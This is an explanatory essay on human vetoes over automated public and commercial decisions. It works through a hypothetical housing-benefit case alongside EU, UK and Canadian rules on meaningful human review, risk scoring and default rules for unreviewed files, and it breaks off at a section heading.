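# Human Vetoes over Automated Decisions and the Role of Civil-Society Representatives

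## What a human veto over an automated decision is

A human veto over an automated decision is a person's power to stop or undo a decision that software has made about someone. Public bodies use such software to refuse benefits, pick out suspects and sort visa applications. Companies use it to suspend workers and score borrowers. Some of these systems learn from past data, while others follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote. The organisation that uses the system is called the deployer, and in some settings the law requires it to offer human review.

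In a hypothetical city, software decides whether to suspend low-income tenants' housing benefit by comparing payroll records with the income the tenants have declared. It makes 10,000 decisions a month, of which 500 are wrong. For simplicity, this example assumes that all 500 errors are suspensions of benefit for tenants who are entitled to it.

Teresa, a hotel cleaner, is one of the 500. Her employer's payroll system broke down in February, so the hotel paid her two months' wages in March. The software treats the March figure as her normal monthly income, compares it with the lower sum she declared, and estimates a 95% chance that the city is overpaying her. It suspends her benefit on 3 April, a week before her rent is due.

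### Who decided, and who can stop it

Whether the software decided Teresa's case depends on what people in the benefits office did. An automated decision is a decision about a person made by software, or by a person who in practice only passes on the software's output. Suppose a caseworker opens a list of nearly 500 names each morning and clicks "confirm" for every name. The resulting suspensions are automated decisions, even though a person formally made them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes much the same view. It says that a process becomes in effect automated when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, and that deployers whose staff rely heavily on recommendations should presume they are running an automated system.

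In decision support, by contrast, the caseworker opens Teresa's payslips, notices the double payment, rings the hotel and decides for herself. She treats the flag as one piece of information among several.

Deployers have a reason to claim that their software only supports human decisions. From 2015 to 2020 the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials gave more scrutiny to those with higher scores. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) recounts that when campaigners challenged the tool, the Home Office answered that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Palmiotto, a legal scholar, distinguishes three things software can do without making the decision itself. It can triage, which in Teresa's city would mean sending her file to a junior or a senior caseworker. It can raise suspicion,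 so that an investigator calls at her flat. It can also supply evidence, if the payroll comparison goes into her file as proof of undeclared income. Suspicion alone can cause serious harm. When another Home Office tool flagged possible sham marriages, officials followed up with interviews, house visits and delays of up to seventy days before the couple could marry. A veto that applies only to the final decision covers none of these uses.

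A reviewer is a person who examines an automated decision and may veto it. An override is a single use of that veto, on one decision. If a reviewer reads Teresa's file on 4 April and overrides the suspension, the rent gets paid and Teresa may never learn that anything happened.

An ordinary veto lets a suspension go ahead unless somebody steps in, whereas an approval rule blocks it until a caseworker signs it. Under an approval rule, Teresa therefore keeps her money if no caseworker is available.

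An appeal also differs from a veto because the tenant has to start it and ask somebody else to correct the decision. A reviewer with a veto can restore the benefit on her own authority, without waiting for a complaint. Timing alone doesn't distinguish the two, since a reviewer can also veto a decision after it has taken effect.

A London case illustrates the harm that relying on later remedies can do. According to The Independent's *Council threatens to evict woman after wrongly axing housing benefit*, Wandsworth Council stopped the housing benefit of a mother of three in July 2021. She built up some £20,000 in rent arrears, and the council took her to court to evict her. Mark Smulian, writing in Local Government Lawyer, reports that her only remedy was to ask the council to review its own decision and then, if it refused, to seek judicial review. When her lawyers threatened to go to the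 High Court, the council conceded within two days and paid her more than £19,000, three years after it had stopped the benefit. Her lawyers suspect that a fraud-detection algorithm belonging to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the UK's benefits ministry, had marked her as high risk. Nobody has confirmed this, and the council called it an administrative error.

Claimants can also take a dispute to the wrong body. In *London Borough of Wandsworth (25 014 257)* (2026), the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, who handles complaints about English councils, declined to investigate a man's dispute over a housing-benefit overpayment, mostly because the man could reasonably have taken it to a tribunal.

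### One case or the whole system

The reviewer who restored Teresa's benefit used a case veto, a veto over one decision about one person. The software still has the fault, and in May it will affect another tenant whose employer pays late. To deal with the fault, someone needs a system veto, the power to block the adoption of a system or to end its use.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make a similar distinction between real-time oversight, in which a person halts or changes single outputs, and systemic oversight, in which people monitor aggregate results and then redesign or retrain the system. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects one patient's computer-generated report, while a clinical lead suspends the tool for a whole group of conditions. Their systemic category is broader than a system veto because it includes repairing a system as well as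 stopping it. They also note that the person who handles single cases is often the first to notice a pattern and needs a way to report it to someone who can act on it. Their point also applies to vetoes. Teresa's reviewer may see forty double wage payments in a week, but unless she can report them to someone with power over the software, she will keep overriding them one at a time.

### Three things people call a risk score

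"A human checks the high-risk cases" sounds like a clear rule. It can mean three quite different things.

An impact score rates how much harm a whole system could do, and the deployer or a regulator sets it before anyone uses the system. The invented city might give its benefit software 4 out of 5, because a mistake can make a tenant lose her home. That score would be the same for every tenant. A program that schedules street cleaning might get a 1. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into classes instead of giving them numbers, and Palmiotto notes that its list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess eligibility for welfare benefits.

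A case risk score is the system's prediction about one person, such as the chance of fraud or of reoffending. Teresa's is 95%.

An uncertainty score measures how uncertain the system's prediction is in one case. Suppose a second tenant has patchy payroll records and the software puts his chance of being overpaid at 52%. That is close to a coin toss, so the uncertainty is high. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) describes a system that hands doubtful cases to a human, starting with those with the lowest confidence. It calculates confidence as 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the predicted probability, which is twice the distance from an even chance. The second tenant's confidence score is 0.04. Teresa's is 0.90, and so is that of a third tenant whose case risk score is only 5%.

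Teresa's case is therefore high-risk but not uncertain. This matters when the city chooses a trigger, the score or condition that sends a case to a human reviewer. A trigger set at a case risk score of 90% would send her file for review. A trigger for uncertain cases would send the second tenant's file instead, and Teresa's suspension would go ahead without review. Engineers call this second arrangement selective prediction. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes it as a model withholding its decision when it is likely to err and deferring to a human expert, a stronger model or further data collection.

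Yet the software is wrong about Teresa. Scores can be accurate on average and still mislead in a single case. Suppose the city's scores are calibrated, so that it is overpaying 95 of every 100 tenants who score 95%. The other five are entitled to their money. If the software made all 10,000 of its monthly decisions at that score and suspended every time, it would wrongly suspend 500 people, the same number as in the example, and none of those cases would look uncertain. Hospitals face the opposite problem when a model confidently classes high-risk patients as safe. *CURA* (2026), a method for predicting patients' risks with language models, includes a measure of how often this happens.

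Part of the problem is that a single number has to express two kinds of doubt. *Binary classification models with "Uncertain" predictions* (2017) points out that a prediction of 0.5 can mean "50:50" or "don't know". Statisticians call doubt that comes from chance aleatoric, and doubt that comes from missing knowledge epistemic. The standard example of aleatoric doubt, which also appears in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), is a fair coin. After enough tosses there is nothing left to learn about the coin, but the next toss is still unpredictable. The doubt in Teresa's case is epistemic. A phone call to the hotel would settle it, but the software has no field for late wages. Calibration doesn't solve this problem because, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains, a calibrated probability gives the decision-maker no way to estimate how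 far the prediction for a particular person may be from the truth.

### How to describe a reviewer's performance

Now suppose reviewers look at all 10,000 decisions and override 300 of the 500 wrong ones. Their detection rate, d, is the share of reviewed wrong decisions that they override, here 60%. They also override 190 of the 9,500 correct ones, perhaps because tenants told convincing but untrue stories. Their false-override rate, f, is the share of reviewed correct decisions that they override, here 2%.

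Deployers more often quote the override rate, the share of all reviewed decisions that reviewers override. In this example it is 490 out of 10,000, or 4.9%. The rate means very little on its own, because a second team that chose 490 files by drawing lots would have the same one. That team would be useless, since it would override about 25 of the wrong decisions and 465 of the correct ones, making its d and its f both about 5%.

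A designer needs both d and f because reviewers can rely on a machine too much or too little. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces these two failures to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called the first misuse and the second disuse. A reviewer who overrides everything has a d of 100%, but also an f of 100%. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) borrow a distinction from the psychology of perception between sensitivity and response bias. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, and response bias is how readily she reports an error, given the evidence she has. Telling reviewers to be bolder shifts their response bias, which tends to raise both d and f. Giving them the payslips improves their sensitivity, which can raise d without raising f.

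These rates cover only the decisions that reach a reviewer. If the trigger sends on just 100 of the 500 wrong suspensions, a reviewer with a d of 60% corrects 60 and the other 440 stand. Someone also has to decide what counts as "wrong". Teresa's suspension was clearly wrong, because she was entitled to the money. The answer would be less clear if the software checked foreign-born tenants twice as often as others but each individual suspension was correct. Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors too, and note that a reviewer can't detect unfairness until someone has chosen a standard of fairness.

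Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The caseworker who clicks "confirm" down her list may be able to read a payslip, but she never opens one. Experiments can test how strong the tendency is and what weakens it.

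### Who speaks for the people affected

The reviewer in Teresa's city is probably a city employee. Tenants may want someone to represent them at the review, and in this field that person is usually a civil-society representative, someone who speaks for an affected group or a public-interest organisation and works for neither the deployer nor the state. An officer of a tenants' association or an adviser from a welfare-rights charity would qualify. So would the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal group Foxglove, which had no veto over the visa tool but challenged it in court. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before a judge could hear the case. Other groups use publicity. In *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), the British civil-liberties organisation Big Brother Watch used data it had obtained from the ministry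 to attack the scoring of housing-benefit claims.

Worker representatives, such as union delegates and works council members, are similar to civil-society representatives but form a separate category. They speak for a defined workforce, which often elects them, and they usually have an established bargaining relationship with the employer. Many are on the deployer's payroll, which would rule them out as civil-society representatives. Their interests can also differ. When a delivery company's software suspends a driver, the union represents the person affected. In the benefits office, it represents the caseworkers, who might reasonably want to review fewer files each day, while Teresa would want them to review more. The EDPS also lists workers' representatives and affected communities separately when it recommends involving both.

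They are usually defending one of a handful of fundamental rights. Teresa's benefit falls under the right to social security. Liberty is at stake where police or courts use a score to help decide whom to arrest or detain. The visa tool raised the question of non-discrimination. The sham-marriage checks, in which officials asked couples about their sex lives, raised the question of privacy. The right to an effective remedy supports all of these rights, and it depends on people knowing what there is to challenge. In the Wandsworth case, the DWP said it could not verify whether its algorithm had profiled the woman.

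## Deciding which decisions must be open to a veto

A deployer in the EU, the UK or the Canadian federal government must open some decisions to human review. To identify them, it has to ask whether software really makes the decision, then whether the effect on the person is legal or similarly significant, and finally whether a legal list or an impact score requires human involvement. A system can meet one of these tests but not another. For example, software that only advises an official may fall outside the data protection rules on automated decisions and still be on the EU's list of high-risk AI.

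### Is the decision automated?

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition in principle. A deployer can therefore break the rule even if nobody objects.

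A deployer may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or the person explicitly consents. Teresa's city could hardly rely on contract or consent, because her benefit isn't paid under a contract and consent means little from someone who needs the money for rent. The city would therefore need a law that permits automatic suspensions.

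A bank can more easily rely on a contract, but it must then let a refused borrower give her side, contest the refusal and have a person intervene. She has to ask for that intervention, so it is closer to an appeal than to a veto. A bank could comply with Article 22 without having anyone review refusals until someone complains.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are permitted. The proposal would also let deployers use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. Mondaq's *The GDPR*, an overview from July 2026, still describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. A bank should check that the looser wording has become law before planning around it.

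Most deployers can point to a human somewhere in the process and so can argue that a decision was not "solely" automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, the agency described its method in general terms, withheld the details and argued that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

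The judges relied partly on a finding that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases", which Verfassungsblog (2023) points out came from the German court that had referred the case. They were also concerned about a gap in protection. TLT's *SCHUFA case* notes that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain a method it had never seen. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes a warning that treating the score as mere preparation would invite deployers to circumvent Article 22.

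A decision may therefore count as automated even if an official signs it. Suppose a private company calculated Teresa's 95% score and sent it to the city, and caseworkers suspended almost everyone who scored above 90%. On the SCHUFA reasoning, the company's score could be the decision. But that ruling concerned a score used for a contract, so applying it to a benefits office would extend it.

Fraud detection is harder to classify, because a flag may lead only to an investigation. The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that public bodies may select people by risk score without a specific law if a meaningful human assessment follows. The public bodies must first examine and address the risk of discrimination, then reassess it periodically. A city that wants a list of files to check can apply this rule, but it does little to protect the people on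 the list, who may face house visits before anyone clears them. Palmiotto argues more generally that the legal categories don't fit systems that assist officials without replacing them.

### Is the effect serious enough?

Teresa is legally entitled to housing benefit, and EU guidelines on Article 22 list denial of that benefit as an example of a legal effect. The phrase "similarly significant" extends the rule to decisions that do serious harm without changing anyone's legal position. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

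A deployer has to use judgment for decisions that fall between these and trivial ones, such as the order in which a website lists its articles. Duration and reversibility are good guides, but they depend on the person's circumstances. A city that restores a benefit after a month may call the suspension temporary, but Teresa's rent is due in a week. Interim steps can matter as well. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, mention workplace monitoring that led to unsubstantiated disciplinary action, which could hurt a worker long before a dismissal.

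### What makes human involvement meaningful

Under EU guidelines, a deployer can't avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", a line the Dutch regulator took up in its draft guidance, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

The final Dutch guidance, released on 23 July 2025, has four parts, covering reviewers, the technology and its design, the process, and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm doesn't use. That requirement decides Teresa's case, because a reviewer who checks only whether the software added up the figures correctly will confirm the suspension. For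 the review to be meaningful, the reviewer must be able to see the payslips, call the hotel and act on what it says.

Meaningful involvement also takes time. The caseworker who clicks through nearly 500 names would have about 50 seconds for each if she did nothing else in a seven-hour day. Her involvement would be nominal even if she had a law degree and full authority to restore benefits.

In the UK, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, reached a similar view on 14 September 2026. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, rejects the idea that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is sufficient. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports that the committee wants a reviewer informed and independent enough to form a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific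 adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must have permission and practical power to act in the time available.

Independence from the output is a hard standard to meet. A caseworker who sees "95% likely overpaid" at the top of the screen is influenced by the software's estimate before she opens the file. A deployer could hide the score until she has recorded a first view, though neither the EU guidelines nor the committee's test requires that.

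### The UK's looser rule

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A UK deployer can now make most significant decisions by software alone, as long as it tells the person, hears her objections, provides human intervention when she asks for it and lets her contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. According to Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*, the rules apply when a system makes a decision about a person that is both significant and solely automated. The Act defines "solely automated" as having no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as such involvement.

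The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants them to use that power. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, its proposal would put the point about mere presence into regulations and give people enough information to mount an effective challenge. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, was less worried, telling the committee that AI's privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". The committee's proposals are not law, and the government's reply was due by 14 November 2026.

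The ICO has been working out what "meaningful" human involvement requires in practice. The law firm Stevens & Bolton dates the ICO's updated draft guidance to 31 March 2026. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a recruitment tool that ranks candidates by their interview answers. A recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, also has the CVs, and makes the final decision on each person, which the ICO counts as meaningful. If the recruiter read only the twenty top-ranked applications, those twenty people would get a human decision, but the software would have rejected everyone else.

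### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Whether Article 22 applies depends on how a particular decision was made, whereas the EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended use. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing eligibility for public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. An official's signature on the result doesn't by itself exempt a listed system from the high-risk category.

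Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and interrupt the system. A second person must also confirm some biometric matches.

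Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that normal use creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and notify the provider and the authorities. This is a duty to use a system veto, but it falls on the deployer, which has usually just paid for the system and so has a financial reason to keep using it.

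Neither article requires a person to review every case. A city could satisfy Article 14 with software that caseworkers can override and still suspend thousands of tenants whose files nobody opens. The deployer largely decides how many files need a reviewer. As a general principle, the EDPS (2026) checklist on human intervention calls for more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere.

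The duties for listed uses start on 2 December 2027. Until then, a benefits office in the EU has to look mainly to the GDPR. The duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, start on 2 August 2028.

The list also has gaps. Software that only follows rules written by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI, even if a tenant loses her home because of a mistake. Providers can also argue that a listed system performs a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the outcome. They can't use that argument for a system that profiles individuals, such as one that gives Teresa a fraud score.

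### Canada's score

Canada's federal government has the clearest rule tying human involvement to an impact score. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete a questionnaire before they put a system into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for up to 55 points, impacts on people for 52, the project for 22, and the system, algorithm and type of decision for the other 40.

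Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. It may deduct 15% from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of those points. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system is on. The table combines the current score ranges with the rules on human decisions and approval in the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

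| Level | Score | Typical effect of a decision | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | Software may | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible, short-term | Software may | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, ongoing | A human must | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible, perpetual | A human must | Treasury Board |

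At levels III and IV this is an approval rule, so Teresa would keep her money while her file waited.

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. A draft from November 2024, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the dividing line between levels II and III. It required humans to review outputs for "accuracy and appropriateness" at the upper levels and allowed staff to override them at the lower levels. Human involvement still increases with the level, according to the current assessment page, but a department should check the directive in force for its exact duties.

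Suppose Teresa's city used the Canadian questionnaire and its benefit software scored 95 risk points. That is 56% of 169, which puts the software on level III, where a caseworker has to make each final decision. If the city also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over the 80% mark, the resulting deduction lowers the score to 80.75 points, or 48%. That puts the software on level II, where it may suspend tenants by itself. With 61 mitigation points, it would have stayed on level III. Any system with a raw score between 51% and about 58% can drop from level III to level II in this way.

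The city could even do this without consulting any tenants. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that scores zero on it can still earn 67, well above what it needs.

Under this weighting, a system with the maximum score for both its impact on people and its type of decision, but no other points, would have 60 points, or 36%, and be on level II. In practice, a system with such severe effects would probably also score on data and design, but a designer who copies the method should consider a rule that sends any system with a severe, hard-to-reverse effect straight to level III. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so missing information can lower a system's level. A cautious designer would tell them to choose the highest-scoring option instead.

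Departments have some reasons to be careful. They must complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, publish the final result, and update it when the system's function or scope changes. At level II and above, they must also have outside experts review the system.

The Council of Europe, the human-rights organisation with 46 member states, has a method called HUDERIA for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An early proposal for it by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, combined the severity and likelihood of a possible harm into a risk index. The proposal called for more engagement with the people affected when the index was higher. In November 2024, the Council's AI committee adopted a more general, non-binding version that keeps stakeholder engagement as one of its main parts.

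In Canada, a high score puts an official in charge of each case. Under the early HUDERIA proposal, a high score meant that the affected people took part in assessing the whole system. A tenants' association could have told Teresa's city that hotels often pay wages late, which might have saved the caseworkers forty overrides a week. But taking part in the assessment doesn't give the association power to stop the software, and it doesn't help a tenant whose benefit the city has already suspended. A city that can afford both measures should use the score to decide when to put an official in charge of each case and when to involve the affected people in the assessment.

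### Can a deployer escape by adding a nominal reviewer?

Critics say the "solely automated" test is too easy to evade. A city can have one clerk click "confirm", declare that a human decides, and treat Article 22 as not applying. Teresa can't see how long the clerk spent on her file, so she has little chance of proving that no human really made the decision.

Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff reported automating rejections entirely.

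The clerk's click has no legal value. The EU guidelines rule out fabricated involvement, the UK Act requires involvement to be meaningful, and the SCHUFA judges looked at what happened to applicants with low scores rather than at who formally refused them. But it can be hard to prove that a reviewer is only clicking. In Teresa's city the software is correct in 9,500 of 10,000 cases, so a perfect reviewer would confirm 95% of its decisions, while the clerk confirms all of them. Both follow the software "in almost all cases", so the confirmation rate alone won't reliably distinguish them. An investigator would need to know which documents each reviewer opened, how long they took and whether they were free to disagree.

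A better reply is to apply the safeguards whether or not a human is involved, as Canada does. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers a system that contributes to an administrative decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final decision. The guide's examples include estimating the probability of fraud, sorting applications by complexity and summarising a client's file for an officer. A department therefore cannot avoid the required assessment by adding a clerk. The AI Act's list has a similar effect in the EU.

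Canada's rule doesn't apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, national security systems, or software that applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age, without replacing anyone's judgment. It also can't guarantee that the official who makes a level III decision reads the file. Its broad coverage removes the incentive to invent a reviewer at the outset, but a department can still give a real reviewer too little time. Crick cites a harsher criticism from Ben Green, who surveyed 41 oversight policies and doubts that people can reliably do what such rules require of them.

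Genuine human review can also remove some of a tenant's legal rights. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, identifies two roles for human review in UK law. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is a compliance task in its own right. If Teresa's city gives every file to a careful caseworker, its decisions are no longer solely automated, and the special rights to notice, human intervention and challenge no longer apply. Teresa is probably better off with the caseworker, but when the caseworker is wrong, she has only general data protection rights and the ordinary appeal. A city can avoid this loss by telling every tenant that software played a part and letting her contest the result, even if a caseworker signed it.

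## Choosing what the veto does and what happens if nobody acts

Once a city knows which decisions need a reviewer, it has to decide what the reviewer can do and what happens to the files she never reaches.

### Before or after the decision takes effect

Teresa's reviewer acted on 4 April, a day after the suspension and six days before the rent was due. If the file had reached the reviewer in May, her override would have restored the money but not undone the missed rent payment. A veto that comes before the decision takes effect avoids this problem. It is the only useful kind when nobody can reverse the harm, for example when a government deports someone to a country where he is in danger.

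Reviewing afterwards suits decisions that can't wait. A bank that suspects a thief is using a customer's card has to block the card within seconds, and a wrong block does little harm if a reviewer lifts it quickly. A later review can also be better informed, because the customer by then knows about the decision and can explain the purchase.

A notice period offers some of both advantages. If the city wrote to Teresa on 3 April and suspended her benefit on 17 April, that would leave two weeks for her to send in her payslips and for a reviewer to read them.

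Giving a person limited time to stop a machine is an old idea in engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation, from a human doing the whole job to a computer doing it without having to report to anyone. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out only if the human approves. At level 6, it carries out the action unless the human stops it within a limited time. At level 7, it acts and then informs the human. Aviation researchers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. In a benefits office, level 5 corresponds to an approval rule and level 6 to an ordinary veto.

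### What happens to the files nobody opens

A notice period gives reviewers more time to get to each file, but it doesn't increase their total working hours each month. Suppose all 10,000 of the software's decisions are suspensions, and the city's reviewers can examine 1,000 randomly chosen files a month.

The default changes the outcome only for the 9,000 files that nobody reviews. The reviewed files contain about 50 wrong suspensions, and reviewers with a detection rate of 60% stop 30 of them under either default. If suspensions go ahead unless somebody stops them, the 9,000 tenants whose files go unreviewed lose their benefit, including about 450 who are entitled to it. If suspensions need approval, all 9,000 keep their benefit while they wait, including about 8,550 who aren't entitled to it.

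So for each month the files wait, the city overpays 19 tenants to spare one a wrongful suspension. That is worthwhile if wrongful suspensions often lead to arrears and a court summons, as in Wandsworth, but not if most tenants get their money back within days. The overpaid tenants may suffer too, because they run up a debt that the city can later collect.

The approval rule also becomes harder to sustain over time because the queue grows by 9,000 files a month and would reach 108,000 after a year. Managers would probably tell reviewers to speed up long before then. To clear all 10,000 files each month with the same staff, they would have to cut each review from 20 minutes to two, and reviewers would end up like the caseworker who clicks "confirm".

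Waiting does the most harm to people who aren't yet receiving payments. If the software handled new claims instead of suspensions, an approval rule would leave thousands of applicants without rent money while they waited. The city could let the software grant claims at once and require approval only for refusals and suspensions. Delay can also endanger someone other than the person under review, such as a child whose parents are reported to child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a high enough score in child-welfare screening starts an investigation unless a supervisor stops it.

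### Approving something without noticing it

An approval rule helps only if the reviewer understands what she is approving. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who flew eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each scenario contained a conflict, either because the instruction combined incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation carried it out wrongly. The pilots could reject what the automation proposed, but they often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the proposed action go ahead. They did particularly badly when the automation was at fault, and were most likely to miss its faults when it did more than they expected.

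Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains that when a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits already stored for the approach, and pilots often don't check. A caseworker could likewise approve Teresa's suspension without realising that the software will also start reclaiming her February payment. The approval screen should therefore list everything that will happen if the caseworker approves.

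The pilots in this experiment all worked by consent, so it doesn't show which default catches more errors. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, compared consent with exception, but it asked about preferences and experience rather than measuring performance. The pilots strongly preferred consent, mostly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. Simulator experiments with people supervising drones have measured performance, with mixed results. Consent had clear advantages in one, while in another, operators working by exception showed signs of automation bias.

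The pilots' preferences make sense for a cockpit, where somebody is watching under either rule. In a benefits office, managing by exception can mean that nobody opens the file. A heavy workload is therefore a weaker reason to let benefit suspensions proceed without approval than to let an autopilot act without it.

### Protecting people in one direction

A one-way veto lets a reviewer cancel a suspension but not impose one. Tenants have no reason to fear a review, and a prejudiced reviewer can't use it to take anyone's benefit away. This limit doesn't reduce accuracy in Teresa's city, because all the software's errors are wrongful suspensions. A one-way veto would be dangerous where the software can also be too lenient, for example if it gave a low risk score to a family that was hurting a child. Reviewers there need to be able to overrule the software in both directions.

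Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, applies a one-way rule to humanitarian aid, under which software may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". The AllotNet model ranks households when there isn't enough aid for everyone and plans within a budget. A person judges the cases, can veto the result and can ask why a household is ranked where it is. This is one laboratory's rule rather than a standard for aid agencies, and Nowak has so far trained the model only on synthetic data.

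The rule prevents automatic refusals, but people can still go without aid. Nowak cites UN plans for 2026 that aim to reach 135 million of the 239 million people in need. If an agency has money for 600 households and 1,000 are in the queue, the last 400 get nothing even though nobody has rejected them. Ranking errors then have the same effect as wrongful refusals. Nowak reports that Togo's Novissi programme, which ranked households using mobile-phone data, missed 53% of eligible households in its rural evaluation. An agency that adopts the rule should set a deadline for a person to decide each case, and have reviewers check some files from the bottom of the queue. Each time reviewers move a household up, another household moves down.

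A one-way check can also work against the person it concerns. In November 2022 the UK Home Office began using a tool that recommended whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag or switch to a handheld tracker. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint from the privacy group, describes how caseworkers' decisions were then checked for quality. According to the group's reading of the training materials, the checker could send a decision back for amendment if the caseworker chose the handheld tracker, but only gave feedback if the caseworker kept the ankle tag.

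### What an override does to the decision

With a final override, Teresa's reviewer restores the benefit and the city pays the rent money without a manager having to agree. This is the quickest remedy, but the city has to trust the reviewer with its money.

A suspensive veto only pauses the decision until somebody else rules on it. It suits a reviewer who can spot a problem but can't resolve it, perhaps because the hotel's payroll office is closed until Monday. It could also suit an outsider, such as a tenants' adviser, whom the council would not allow to award benefits. The pause helps Teresa because she keeps her money in the meantime, but a new applicant would have to wait without any. A suspensive veto therefore needs a deadline and a rule about who gets paid until then.

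The reviewer might instead send the case back for a new decision. If it returns to the same software with the same payroll data, Teresa will score 95% again. The city has to correct the data first or give the case to a person. Even after a final override, somebody should record that the March wages covered two months, or the software may suspend her again.

The review form also needs to include the outcome the reviewer thinks is right. Privacy International found that the ankle-tag tool could recommend keeping the tag or switching to the handheld tracker, but not ending the tracking, and the review forms had no template for that outcome. Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, the Home Office carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews and ended tracking in 0.9% of them, or about 16 cases. The rate may be low partly because of who was wearing the tags, but a caseworker who thought tracking was unjustified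 had no obvious way to act on that view. The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023, although Privacy International points to a letter from May 2024 that mentions an automated recommendation.

### Who has to give reasons

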